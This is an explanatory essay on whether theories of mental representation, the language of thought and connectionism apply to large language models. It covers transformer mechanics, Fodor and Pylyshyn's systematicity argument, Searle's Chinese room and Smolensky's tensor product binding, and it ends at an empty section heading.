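# Theories of mental representation and the computational theory of thought as a basis for evaluating language models

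## What a mental representation is and how a language model processes text

A mental representation is a state inside a mind that is about something, such as a memory of Paris or the judgment that a cab is approaching. Theories of mental representation try to explain what makes such a state about its subject. According to the computational theory of thought, thinking is computation over these states. Philosophers and cognitive scientists developed both with people and animals in mind. They can now also apply them to large language models, which are neural networks that produce text by predicting it one piece at a time.

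Suppose someone asks a language model which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and it answers "Paris". One explanation is that the model answered correctly because something inside it stood for the city of Paris. Another is that the model learned a pattern from its training text, where "Paris" often appears near "Eiffel Tower", and would produce the word whether or not anything inside it stood for a city.

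The two readers agree on every word of the output. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes both ends of the range between them. At one end, a program stores the statement "Paris is the capital of France" in a database and retrieves it when asked, and the statement causes its answer. At the other, a system merely conforms to a rule, meaning that its answers match what the rule describes, whatever process produces them. Conformity is easy to achieve, and a network that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs may conform equally to a rule about pointy ears and a rule about slitted pupils. A giant table with a reply to every possible question would also conform.

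*Mental Representation* (Martínez, 2025) starts the history of the idea of mental representation with Aristotle, who compared perception to wax that takes the imprint of a signet ring without the gold. In 1874, Franz Brentano made "direction toward an object" the mark of the mental. The idea of generating thoughts mechanically, from a basic vocabulary and a set of rules, goes back to Ramon Llull in the thirteenth century and runs through Leibniz to the logical notation that Gottlob Frege published in 1879. Twentieth-century cognitive science combined the two ideas when it began to explain what minds do as computation over representations.

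### Vehicle, content and format

A car's fuel gauge illustrates the main terms. When the needle points to half, its position is the vehicle, the physical state that represents the fuel level. Its content is that the tank is half full. Its format is how the vehicle is structured, which here is an angle that varies smoothly with the fuel level. A digital display could have the same content in a different format, made of separate numerals whose order matters, since "24" and "42" are different amounts. If the float in the tank sticks and the needle stays at half while the tank runs dry, the gauge misrepresents the fuel level, because it still has the content that the tank is half full and that content is now false.

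According to Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, a representation takes part in a process only because of its vehicle, while its content specifies the condition under which the representation is accurate.

The gauge is a poor guide to thoughts in one respect, because it has its meaning as a result of engineers calibrating it and drivers consulting it. Thoughts are supposed to have meaning without such arrangements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* observes that people could think about how to negotiate an intersection before anyone had agreed on road signs. Martínez makes a related point about tree rings. A forester can tell a tree's age from them, but it is awkward to call them representations because nothing in the tree uses them. People also build language models and interpret their outputs, so it is fair to ask whether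 a given inner state means something for the model or only for the people who study it.

Engineers use the word "representation" more freely than philosophers do. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, state in a footnote that they use "representations" and "activations" interchangeably. Activations are the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input, so every working network has representations in this sense. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, accept this usage in engineering but object when researchers move from it to claims about how a model represents reality.

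Philosophers use "representation" in a stricter sense, to mean an inner state that is about something, can be right or wrong about it, and guides what the system does. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, treat the possibility of error as what separates a representation from a mere causal effect, which cannot be mistaken about anything. This possibility is hard to explain. Suppose a horse in bad light sets off the state that dogs usually set off. A theory has to explain why the state means "dog" and is wrong this time, instead of meaning "dog or badly lit horse" and being right. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

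### Four questions in one

With these terms the readers' dispute breaks up into several questions, and a person can answer one without having answered the rest.

The status question, as Martínez calls it, is whether something is a representation at all. Nearly everyone agrees that a river pebble represents nothing and that some activity in the brain's visual pathways probably represents something. Theorists disagree about cases in between, such as the alarm calls of vervet monkeys and the chemical signalling of bacteria. A theory that counts too many things as representations leaves the second reader no way to state their doubts, while one that is too strict may exclude much of the brain as well as the language model.

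If a state is a representation, there is a further question about what it represents. The state that leads a model to answer "Paris" might represent the city or the word, among other things. Neuroscientists face a similar choice when they want to say that activity in V4, a visual area of the brain, represents the colour of an object rather than the activity in an earlier visual area. The question is more pressing for language models, because many of them have had contact with the world only through text. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) asks both whether such models can represent anything and, if so, what. Some theorists think nobody can determine whether a state is a representation without also determining what it represents, but many others treat the two questions as fairly independent.

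The format of a representation limits which computations the system can carry out with it. An inner state about Paris might be built like a sentence, with one part for the Eiffel Tower and another for the city, or it might be a point in a space where nearby points stand for similar places. Mallory, in *Formats of representation in large language models*, warns against expecting a whole model to use one format, since a single network may contain several kinds of vehicle in several formats, much as a natural language has both names and sentences.

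The representational theory of mind, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Representation* defines it, treats a psychological state as a relation between an agent and a representation, so a representation alone is not a belief. For example, one person can believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris while another only imagines it, though both represent the same thing. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, therefore examine a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act separately. Someone could accept that a model has a state that represents Paris, and even accept an account of that state's format, but still deny that the model believes anything.

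### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

If a language model has mental representations, its internal states carry them. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. Given the unfinished sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in", software first cuts the text into tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words or fragments of words. The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers it learned for that token during training. At this stage, "Tower" has the same vector as it would in a sentence about the Tower of London.

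The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector at a position and adds the result back to it, so the running vector is the original token vector plus everything the layers have added so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and the layers affect one another only through it. For example, the open model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers at each position.

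Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions. It consists of several attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes, for the position it is updating, a weighted sum over that position and all earlier ones:

output at position i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ · xⱼW, for all j ≤ i

Here xⱼ is the running vector at position j, W is a matrix belonging to the head, and aᵢⱼ is the share that position j gets. The shares add up to one and depend on how well a "query" vector computed at position i matches a "key" vector computed at position j. Elhage and colleagues stress that the shares determine which positions the head takes information from, and W separately determines what information it takes.

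The feed-forward block processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The non-linear function's outputs are the network's "neurons".

In the example, the model computes its prediction from the vector at the last token, "in". That token alone is little help in predicting the next one, but its position is the only one from which the heads can draw on the whole sentence, so anything "Eiffel" contributes has to reach it through attention. After the final layer, one more matrix turns the last vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard function converts the scores into probabilities. Software then picks a token, ideally "Paris", appends it to the text and repeats the process.

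The stream holds thousands of numbers, while a single head often works with only 64 or 128 dimensions. Different heads can therefore store different information in separate parts of the space, where it stays until a later layer removes it. For this reason, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares the stream to an addressable memory. According to *GHC* (2026), several recent large models have adopted a multi-stream variant instead of using one stream per position. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) studies a design with several parallel streams and notes that most methods for looking inside models assume just one.

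A vehicle could be in the model's weights or in its activations. The weights are the numbers in the matrices. Training sets them, and afterwards they stay the same for every prompt. The activations exist only while the model processes a particular text. In the gauge, the fixed wiring corresponds to the weights and the moving needle to the activations. Mallory recommends distinguishing the contents stored in weights from the contents of passing activations, and the Paris case shows why. Whatever enables the model to give the same answer tomorrow must be in the weights, while a state that stands for Paris during this one exchange would be a pattern of activations.

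### How training sets the weights

Training begins with next-token prediction. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce this penalty. Developers repeat this over a corpus that often contains trillions of words. The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Given only a question about the capital of France, it may well continue with more quiz questions.

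Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, groups the methods by the source of the training signal. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from examples of good responses. In preference tuning, it learns from a trained judge. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the common version, in which developers train a reward model on human annotations and then use its scores to train the language model. The third method uses tasks that a program can check, for instance by running tests on code or comparing an answer with the known one.

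These stages reward different things. Predicting what people write about Paris is different from answering questions about Paris correctly, even if the first helps a lot with the second. Any theory that derives a state's content from its function has to take into account which stage gave the state its function.

### Task, algorithm and implementation

People could have a transformer's arithmetic written out in full and still disagree about what the model is doing. The vision researcher David Marr gave a way to understand this in 1982, when he argued that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels: the problem it solves, the representations and procedures it uses to solve it, and the physical parts that carry them out. Take an adding machine, an example Egan also uses. Its task is to find the sum of two numbers. Its algorithm might be to add decimal digits column by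 column and carry, or to count up from the first number by ones. Its implementation might be gears or transistors. Knowing that the machine adds, or that it is made of gears, is not enough to determine which procedure it follows.

Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, applies the scheme to language models and finds the middle level missing. The task, predicting the next token, and the hardware are clear enough, but the algorithm remains poorly characterised. Next-token prediction describes the first stage of training better than the later ones, but the gap Kelly points to is real. The two readers also disagree about this level, but "it only predicts the next word" describes a task and "it got the answer right" describes success at one, so neither remark identifies the algorithm's states and procedures.

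Researchers look for those states with two basic tools. The first is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a feature, such as the country where a landmark stands, from a model's activations. If the probe succeeds on landmarks it was not trained on, the activations carry that information, whether or not the model uses it.

An intervention is a change made to the activations to see how the output changes. For example, researchers might replace part of the running vector with the corresponding part from a sentence about the Colosseum. If the model's answer changed from "Paris" to "Rome", that would show that the answer depends on the part they replaced.

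## The classical view that thinking is computation over structured symbols

The classical view concerns the middle of Marr's three levels, the representations and procedures a system uses to perform its task. It holds that the representations have a grammar, as sentences do, and that the procedures depend only on the representations' grammatical form. Its supporters call this system of inner symbols a language of thought. It differs from every spoken language, and thinkers cannot observe it by introspection.

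### From Turing's machine to Fodor's language of thought

In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine to define precisely what a person does when calculating by rule with pencil and paper. The machine has a tape divided into squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of instructions. A typical instruction is "in state 3, on reading a 1, write a 0, move one square left and go to state 5". The instructions identify symbols only by their shape, so a machine can follow them without understanding what the symbols stand for.

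In logic, meanwhile, Frege and his successors wrote rules of inference that anyone can apply just by looking at how the formulas are built. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* attributes the classical view's explanatory power to the combination of this work with Turing's. Logic showed that form captures most of deductive reasoning, and Turing showed, roughly, that a machine can carry out any process that someone can specify formally. Together, these results gave at least a rough account of how reason could arise from matter, which Descartes had thought impossible.

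In the 1960s, Hilary Putnam proposed that a mental state such as pain is like a state in a Turing machine's table. Its relations to inputs, outputs and other states define it, whatever the system is made of, so a human and an octopus could share it. The proposal worked less well for thoughts, because a Turing machine is in one table state at a time, while a person has many beliefs at once. A list of separate states also doesn't explain why the belief that it is raining is related to the belief that it is raining and cold. Jerry Fodor, who made these criticisms with Ned Block in 1972, in effect treated thoughts as symbols on the machine's tape instead of as states of the machine.

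Fodor's *The Language of Thought* (1975) argued from the psychology of its day, which explained perception and concept learning as forming and testing hypotheses, and decisions as working out and comparing the consequences of possible actions. These are computations, and they need a medium in which to state the hypotheses and consequences. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor considered these models the only "remotely plausible" ones and thought a remotely plausible theory was better than none. That argument depended on the lack of rivals, and neural networks became a rival in the 1980s. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, report that defenders now tend to treat the view as a working hypothesis to be compared with others on the evidence.

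### The two theses

The first of the view's two theses is about attitudes such as believing and wanting. For belief, it runs:

*A person S believes that P if and only if S stands in the belief relation to an inner symbol that means that P.*

Hoping that P and wanting P are different relations to a symbol with the same meaning. Each relation is computational, meaning it consists in what the system does with the symbol. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a symbol might count as a belief because perception typically produces it and the system draws inferences from it and combines it with desires to choose actions. Philosophers say that such a symbol is in the "belief box", a metaphor for this role rather than a place in the brain.

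On this account, a belief involves a thinker, a symbol and what the symbol means. The symbol is physical, so it can cause other thoughts and actions, which an abstract proposition could hardly do. The account also explains how someone can believe that Mark Twain was a writer without believing that Samuel Clemens was, because the person has two symbols for the same man and has never connected them.

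The other thesis is about thinking:

*Thinking is a causal sequence of inner symbols in which the form of the symbols determines each step.*

"Form" here refers to the structure of symbols. Some symbols are simple, and others are complex, with simpler symbols as parts. The meaning of a complex symbol depends on what its parts mean and how they are arranged. Classical theorists appeal to form to explain why thoughts usually make sense as a sequence. One thought could cause another without being rationally connected to it, but thinking would be of little use to a mind that worked that way.

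### How a process blind to meaning can preserve truth

Take a machine that writes formulas with "&" for "and", "∨" for "or", and brackets. It has one rule, which is to write X whenever it finds a formula of the form (X & Y). To apply the rule it has to find where X ends, and it can do this by counting brackets:

1. Skip the opening bracket and set a counter to zero.
2. Copy the symbols that follow, adding one to the counter at each opening bracket and subtracting one at each closing bracket.
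3. On reaching "&" with the counter at zero, stop and keep the copy. On reaching "∨" with the counter at zero, discard it, because the formula has the wrong form.

Given ((A ∨ B) & C), the machine skips the first bracket. It copies the second bracket and raises the counter to one. It then copies A, ∨ and B, followed by the closing bracket, which returns the counter to zero. The next symbol is "&", so the machine stops, having written (A ∨ B).

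If A means that the cab is early, B that it is late, and C that it is raining, the machine has gone from "the cab is early or late, and it is raining" to "the cab is early or late". This step can never lead from a true premise to a false conclusion, because a formula (X & Y) is true only when X and Y are both true. Modus ponens, the rule for inferring "Y" from "if X then Y" and "X", works in the same way.

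The machine doesn't use any of these meanings. Its rule is safe because the position of "&" in a formula corresponds to what "&" contributes to the formula's truth. If "&" had meant "or", the machine would have followed the same steps and sometimes derived a false formula from a true one. On this view, the thinking brain is what Daniel Dennett describes as a syntactic engine that drives a semantic one.

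A simple network can reach the same conclusion differently. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) describes a network in which activity in a node labeled "A & B" causes activity in a node labeled "A". The labels are only for the reader, and swapping them would not change the network's behavior. The node for "A & B" does not contain the node for "A". In the symbol machine, by contrast, the formula A is literally part of the formula A & B, and altering the formula alters what the machine does. The machine's rule also covers C & D, while the network needs another connection for it.

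### The argument of 1988

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, which models the mind as a network of simple units with weighted connections. They agreed with connectionists that minds have representations, but objected that connectionist theory recognised only causal relations among them, whereas several features of thought seem to require part-whole relations.

One such feature is productivity. People can in principle think indefinitely many thoughts, and a finite brain can do that only by building them from a finite stock of parts, with rules it can apply repeatedly. This argument is open to challenge because it relies on an idealisation, since nobody ever thinks more than finitely many thoughts. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed out that people struggle with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn replied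 that people easily follow the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, which also puts one clause inside another, and in which the dog chased a cat, which ate a rat, which lived in the house. They added that people do better with more time or with pencil and paper, which suggests that the limit lies in memory and attention. Still, they did not want their case to depend on an idealisation that their opponents rejected.

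They relied instead on systematicity, which concerns thoughts that people do have. The argument has five steps:

1. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and the same holds for other relations.
2. To think a thought is to have a representation with that content.
3. So a mind that can form one of the two representations can form the other.
4. If both consist of the same parts in different arrangements, this is what one would expect. If each is a whole without parts, it is a coincidence.
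5. So mental representations have parts and a grammar.

If the ability to speak a language were not systematic, it would be like knowing a phrase book. A tourist can learn from one how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without learning how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker is in that position. Fodor and Pylyshyn were willing to bet that animals are systematic too, so that an animal able to learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle could also learn to pick the one in which the triangle is larger. Some critics deny that thought is systematic, and McLaughlin (2009), in *Systematicity redux*, defends the premise against them by spelling out what it means.

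Getting the same result without a grammar is harder than it looks. Suppose a network represents that John loves Mary by switching on three features, "John as agent", "loving" and "Mary as patient". It switches on six to represent that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally. But the same six would be on if John hated Mary and Bill loved Sally, because nothing connects Mary to the loving rather than the hating. More specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would remove the ambiguity, but the network would then need about as many features as a language has sentences.

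The remaining feature is inferential coherence. People who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q". A symbol system uses the same operation for both inferences, as the bracket-counting machine does. A network with a separate node for each premise could make one inference but not the other, or could simplify only an arbitrary subset of premises, but minds with such gaps do not seem to exist.

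Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded with a dilemma. If a network lacks structured representations or processes that respond to their structure, it leaves these features of thought unexplained. If it has both, it is a symbol system built out of a network, and the classical view is the right account of how it thinks. They had no objection to the second possibility, since an ordinary computer is also a network of simple switches, and it manipulates symbols at the level at which it processes representations. Paul Smolensky tried to escape the dilemma with tensor products, which bind a vector for a role to a vector for whatever fills it.

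### Aizawa's objection and the reply "by default"

Kenneth Aizawa's *Explaining Systematicity* (1997) compares the systematicity argument for the classical view with explanations from the history of science, and argues that the argument sets a standard that "not even Classicism" can meet.

*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues, 2026) sets out his counterexample. A machine has symbols for John, Mary and Jane and for loving, hating and fearing. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the reversals. The meaning of each sentence depends on its parts and their arrangement, so its symbol system is fully compositional. Yet the machine can represent that John loves Mary but not that Mary loves John. Step 4 of the argument must therefore also assume that the grammar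 allows the names to change places.

Aizawa draws a comparison with astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun in the sky. Ptolemy, who put the Earth at the centre, could accommodate this only by adding an assumption that the two planets move in line with the Sun. For Copernicus it followed from the basic arrangement, because both planets orbit closer to the Sun than the Earth does. Aizawa thinks classicists and connectionists are both in Ptolemy's position. He argues that requiring a grammar that can build ever longer sentences does not help, since it may guarantee that a system able to represent S can also represent "not S" without guaranteeing anything about John and Mary.

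Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, give the classicist's reply that symbol systems are systematic by default. They accept that someone can design an unsystematic one, but only by using a more complicated rule. The simple rule lets any three terms fill the places in "_ introduced _ to _". To block some of the combinations, a designer has to sort the terms into classes and restrict each place to one class, and this added complexity needs a justification. By contrast, a network that represents one such sentence need not be able to represent any other.

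Goodale and Mascarenhas illustrate the difference with a language of four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could use the language perfectly by storing a list of all four, which might even be the most efficient way to store it. But if every speaker turned out to have all four sentences, an analysis into two names and a relation would explain why, while the list would not. They therefore treat systematicity as more than a matter of behaviour, since a system's correct handling of every rearrangement may not explain why it succeeds.

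The reply is reasonable, but it weakens the original claim. Structure no longer guarantees systematicity, and part of the explanation now comes from the assumption that minds have simple grammars in which names are interchangeable. In *Right and Wrong Reasons for Compositionality*, Werning similarly holds that systematicity has less to do with compositionality than with semantic categories. Defenders of neural networks can also appeal to simplicity. If training pushes a network towards simple solutions, and the simple solution treats names alike, the network might become systematic for a comparable reason. Experiments can test whether training does this.

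### Six marks of a language of thought

*The Best Game in Town* (Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, 2023) mostly sets aside systematicity and productivity. Maps also have parts that people can recombine, so structure alone does not make a format language-like. The paper proposes six more specific marks of a language-like format, most of which suggest something a researcher could look for in a language model's activations.

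| Mark | What it means | What it would look like in a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete constituents | Separate parts stand for an individual and for each of its features. | On reading about a pink square, the model has one component for the colour and another for the shape, and a researcher can delete either and leave the other intact. |
| Role-filler independence | A part stays the same whatever role it fills, and a role stays the same whatever fills it. | The component for Mary is the same in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Exchanging the fillers makes the model answer as if it had read the other sentence. |
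| Predicate-argument structure | The system applies a predicate to a subject, and the result can be true or false. | After "John is tall and Mary is short", the activations tie tallness to John, beyond registering that the text mentions both. |
| Logical operators | There are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if". | One component for "not" has the same effect on any claim that it combines with. |
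| Inferential promiscuity | Representations are available for inference automatically, without help from a spoken language. | A fact from the prompt feeds many different conclusions, and the model need not write out the steps. |
| Abstract content | A symbol can stand for a category without any sensory detail. | The same state stands for bottles whether the text names one in English, names one in French or only describes one. |

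None of the marks is strictly necessary, but Quilty-Dunn and colleagues expect them to occur together, so finding one makes the rest more likely. They also allow that one mind may contain several languages of thought alongside images and other formats. Finding two or three of the marks in a model would therefore be some evidence for a language of thought, and finding the others in the same states would strengthen that evidence.

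Their evidence from people shows how a researcher can test for a mark. When people hold several objects in visual memory, they can forget an object's colour but remember its orientation, which suggests that the two are separate parts of the representation. They also sometimes attach one object's feature to another, as if the feature were a unit that can move. The evidence for logical operators comes from an experiment in which Piantadosi and colleagues taught people made-up concepts, such as "wudsy" for the tallest object that is either blue or green. Computer models with a full set of built-in logical connectives matched people's learning better than models that only compared new objects with remembered examples.

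Lupyan (2023) disputes the human evidence, arguing in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?* that human cognition fits three of the marks poorly: discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators. If that is right, a model could lack them and still think much as people do. The marks also leave room for disagreement about processing. In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers accepts structured representations but rejects the further claim that thinking is symbolic computation.

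### Does form suffice for meaning?

John Searle's objection in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) would apply even to a system with all six marks. He imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he passes characters back by following the rules, which identify characters only by shape. The rules are good enough to make his answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he still understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, whatever the program is.

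Many critics answer that Searle is only one part of the system, comparable to a computer's processor, and that the whole system of man, rules and characters might understand Chinese even though he does not. Searle replies that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. He would then be the whole system and would still not know what any character meant. But this reply assumes that he must understand whatever goes on in his head. Defenders of the whole system would deny that assumption, and neither side has a neutral way to settle the point.

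Classicists have another answer to Searle, which concedes part of his argument. In the worked inference, the same moves preserved truth under one interpretation of "&" but not under another, so the moves alone do not fix the interpretation. Fodor agreed that symbols do not get their meaning from their shapes, and looked for it in their causal relations to things in the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the official position assumes that the simplest symbols have meanings and explains only how the meanings of complex symbols depend on them. Searle's argument seriously threatens the view that computation alone supplies all meaning. Applied to the official position, it shows that the classical view is incomplete, and that finding well-formed symbols in a language model would not settle what they are about.

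### Does everything compute?

A different objection is that the classical view is too easy to satisfy. Putnam, who helped start the computational approach, argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of abstract machine. Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him contains some pattern of molecular movements with the structure of the word processor WordStar.

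Suppose a program goes through the states A, B, A, B, and a rock warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states, r1, r2, r3 and r4. If we count r1 and r3 as A, and r2 and r4 as B, the rock has also gone through A, B, A, B, so under this mapping it has run the program. If computing requires nothing more than such a mapping, it is trivial to say that a brain or a language model computes over symbols.

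Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that the mapping covers only the transitions that actually occurred. A program also specifies what would happen in other cases, for example that the machine would go from state A to state C if it received a different input. A system implements the program only if its physical states would reliably make all of these transitions, and nothing about the rock ensures that it would have gone to C.

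This condition is not quite enough. Chalmers showed that a system with a reliable clock and a dial could satisfy it for any automaton that takes no input. He therefore also required that a state of the program have several components, each with its own physical counterpart, and that these counterparts affect one another as the program specifies. Few systems meet this requirement for any given complex program.

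A researcher who records a model's activations and then assigns symbols to them has done little more than Putnam did with his mapping. Interventions provide the missing evidence, because they put the model into states it would not otherwise have been in and show whether it then behaves as the symbolic description predicts.

### The classical checklist for a language model

Some things that people expect of a symbol system are not on the list. Fodor and Pylyshyn stress that a classical machine can have its whole program wired in, so nobody has to find rules of logic or grammar written out inside the model. Nor does each symbol need a neuron of its own, since a pattern across many units can serve as a single symbol. The classical view does require the following:

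- **Parts with content.** Some of the model's inner states contain others as parts, and the parts are themselves about something.
- **Stable parts.** A part makes roughly the same contribution wherever it occurs, so that whatever stands for John as the one who loves also stands for John as the one loved.
- **Free recombination.** A model that can represent one arrangement of the parts can represent the others, including arrangements absent from its training data, and its structure explains why.
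- **Operations on form.** One and the same operation handles all inferences of a given form, whatever their subject matter.
- **The right counterfactuals.** When a researcher replaces or rearranges the parts, the model's later states and its output change as the symbolic description predicts.
- **A role for belief.** The model uses the symbols it takes to be true differently from those it merely supposes or quotes.

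## The connectionist view that thinking runs on patterns of activity

Connectionists hold that a thought is a pattern of activity across many simple units, and that one thought leads to the next because weighted connections turn one pattern into another. Their explanation doesn't start from inner symbols. David Rumelhart, James McClelland and their colleagues gave the view its modern form in *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). Paul Smolensky, who contributed to that work, later gave the best-known answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn.

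### Similarity, learning and damage in six units

A distributed representation uses many units, each of which takes part in many representations. Suppose a network has six units, each set to +1 or −1, and represents a horse, a donkey and a teacup by the patterns below. No single unit stands for any of the three. The horse and donkey patterns agree on five units, while the horse and teacup patterns agree on only two, so similar things have similar patterns.

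The six units now connect to an output unit that should be active for things that eat hay. All the connection weights start at zero. Training presents the horse pattern once, with the correct answer, and each weight changes by one sixth of its unit's activity. The output unit's response to any pattern is then the weighted sum of the six activities.

| Pattern | Units 1 to 6 | Response after the lesson | Response after unit 1 is lost |
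|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | +1, +1, +1, −1, +1, −1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Donkey | +1, +1, +1, −1, −1, −1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Teacup | −1, +1, −1, −1, −1, +1 | −0.33 | −0.17 |

The network predicts that donkeys eat hay, though nobody trained it on donkeys or wrote a rule about animals. Removing a unit weakens every response but doesn't change their ranking from strongest to weakest, whereas removing one instruction from an ordinary program may stop it altogether. People with brain damage often lose an ability only in part, and connectionists took this resemblance to their networks as evidence for their view.

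The same overlap also causes problems. If the network learned that horses win races, it would predict that donkeys win them too. Training on new facts also changes the weights that store old ones. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found that a network that had learned one set of addition facts lost most of them when it learned another.

Rumelhart and McClelland's most famous model learned the past tense of English verbs. It received the sound of a verb's stem and produced the sound of its past tense, and nothing in it corresponded to the rule "add -ed". They trained it on ten common verbs, most of them irregular, and then on 410 more, most of them regular. For a while it tended toward forms like "comed", as children do, before it recovered. Steven Pinker and Alan Prince objected that the error came from the abrupt change in the training list, and that the model also produced forms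 no child would, such as "membled" as the past tense of "mail".

### Binding John and Mary with tensor products

Patterns of this kind seem badly suited to thoughts in which order matters. If John is the pattern (1, 2) and Mary is (3, 1), adding them gives (4, 3) whether John loves Mary or Mary loves John. Smolensky gave each role, such as lover or beloved, its own pattern and multiplied each name's pattern by the pattern for its role before adding.

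We can represent the role of lover as (1, 1) and the role of loved as (1, −1). Binding a name to a role means multiplying each number in the name by each number in the role. Since the name and the role have two numbers each, this gives four products, which the table shows in two rows.

| | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John as lover | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Mary as loved | 3, −3 | 1, −1 |
| **Sum: John loves Mary** | **4, −2** | **3, 1** |
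| Mary as lover | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| John as loved | 1, −1 | 2, −2 |
| **Sum: Mary loves John** | **4, 2** | **3, −1** |

The two sums differ, so the network can distinguish the two thoughts. It can also recover who plays which part. To find the lover in the first sum, multiply each row by the lover role and add:

- First row: 4 × 1 + (−2) × 1 = 2
- Second row: 3 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 4

Dividing by two, the squared length of the role pattern, gives (1, 2), the pattern for John. The same calculation for the loved role gives 6 and 2, and halving these gives (3, 1), the pattern for Mary.

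Recovery is exact here because the two roles are at right angles, meaning that multiplying them number by number and adding the results gives zero. If the loved role were (1, 0) instead, retrieving the lover would give (2.5, 2.5), which is John plus half of Mary. The size of bindings is another difficulty. With 100 numbers for each name and 10 for each role, a binding takes 1,000 numbers. In "Bill thinks that John loves Mary", the whole inner thought has to fill a role, which takes 10,000. Later designs called vector symbolic architectures usually compress each binding to a fixed length, which makes recovery somewhat noisy.

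Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that Smolensky's sum contains neither name, unlike a sentence, which contains its words. They argued that absent parts cannot cause anything, and so cannot explain why thought is systematic. But structure can apparently matter without separate parts. Changing the sign of the second number in each row above turns "John loves Mary" into "Mary loves John". The same step works for any two names, and the network never extracts either one. Their stronger objection is that connectionism doesn't require a network to use tensor products. A designer chose these roles, and a trained network might or might not arrive at anything similar.

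### Structured thoughts without symbolic computation

The sign change illustrates Chalmers's distinction between two versions of the language of thought. In the representational version, thoughts are structured like sentences. For example, a representation of Biden and one of being president combine into the thought that Biden is president, and each can combine with others. Chalmers traces this version to William of Ockham and finds it hard to deny. The computational version, which he attributes to Fodor, adds that the smallest meaningful items are also the smallest items the computation works on.

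In the machine that simplified formulas by counting brackets, the letter "A" was both the smallest sign with a meaning and the smallest unit the machine worked on, since it copied the letter whole. In the tensor example, the arithmetic works on the numbers 4, −2, 3 and 1, none of which means "John" or "loves". The representation has structure, but the computation works on units smaller than its meaningful parts. Chalmers calls this subsymbolic computation, and he thinks large language models arguably combine it with structured representations of facts. Even a plain sequence of word vectors has a separate constituent for each word, though the individual numbers in a vector often have no clear meaning.

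Classicists tend to answer that such a network merely implements a language of thought. Chalmers objects that a lower-level algorithm implements a higher-level one only if it is a more detailed version of it, with the same outputs for the same inputs. He doubts that the most interesting networks implement any symbolic algorithm in this sense. Putting representations together and taking them apart are a tiny share of the operations that a network can perform on distributed representations, and he suspects that the other operations account for much of what networks can do.

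His evidence is the success of deep learning at tasks where symbolic programs did poorly. This gives his view some support, but only indirectly, since a network could implement a symbolic algorithm for one task and work quite differently on the next. The distinction still holds despite this doubt, and it affects how to interpret the six marks of a language of thought that Quilty-Dunn and colleagues proposed. Those marks, as Chalmers observes, mostly concern representation, so a language model could have them all and still not think in the way that Fodor described.

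### Do networks replace symbols, implement them or approximate them?

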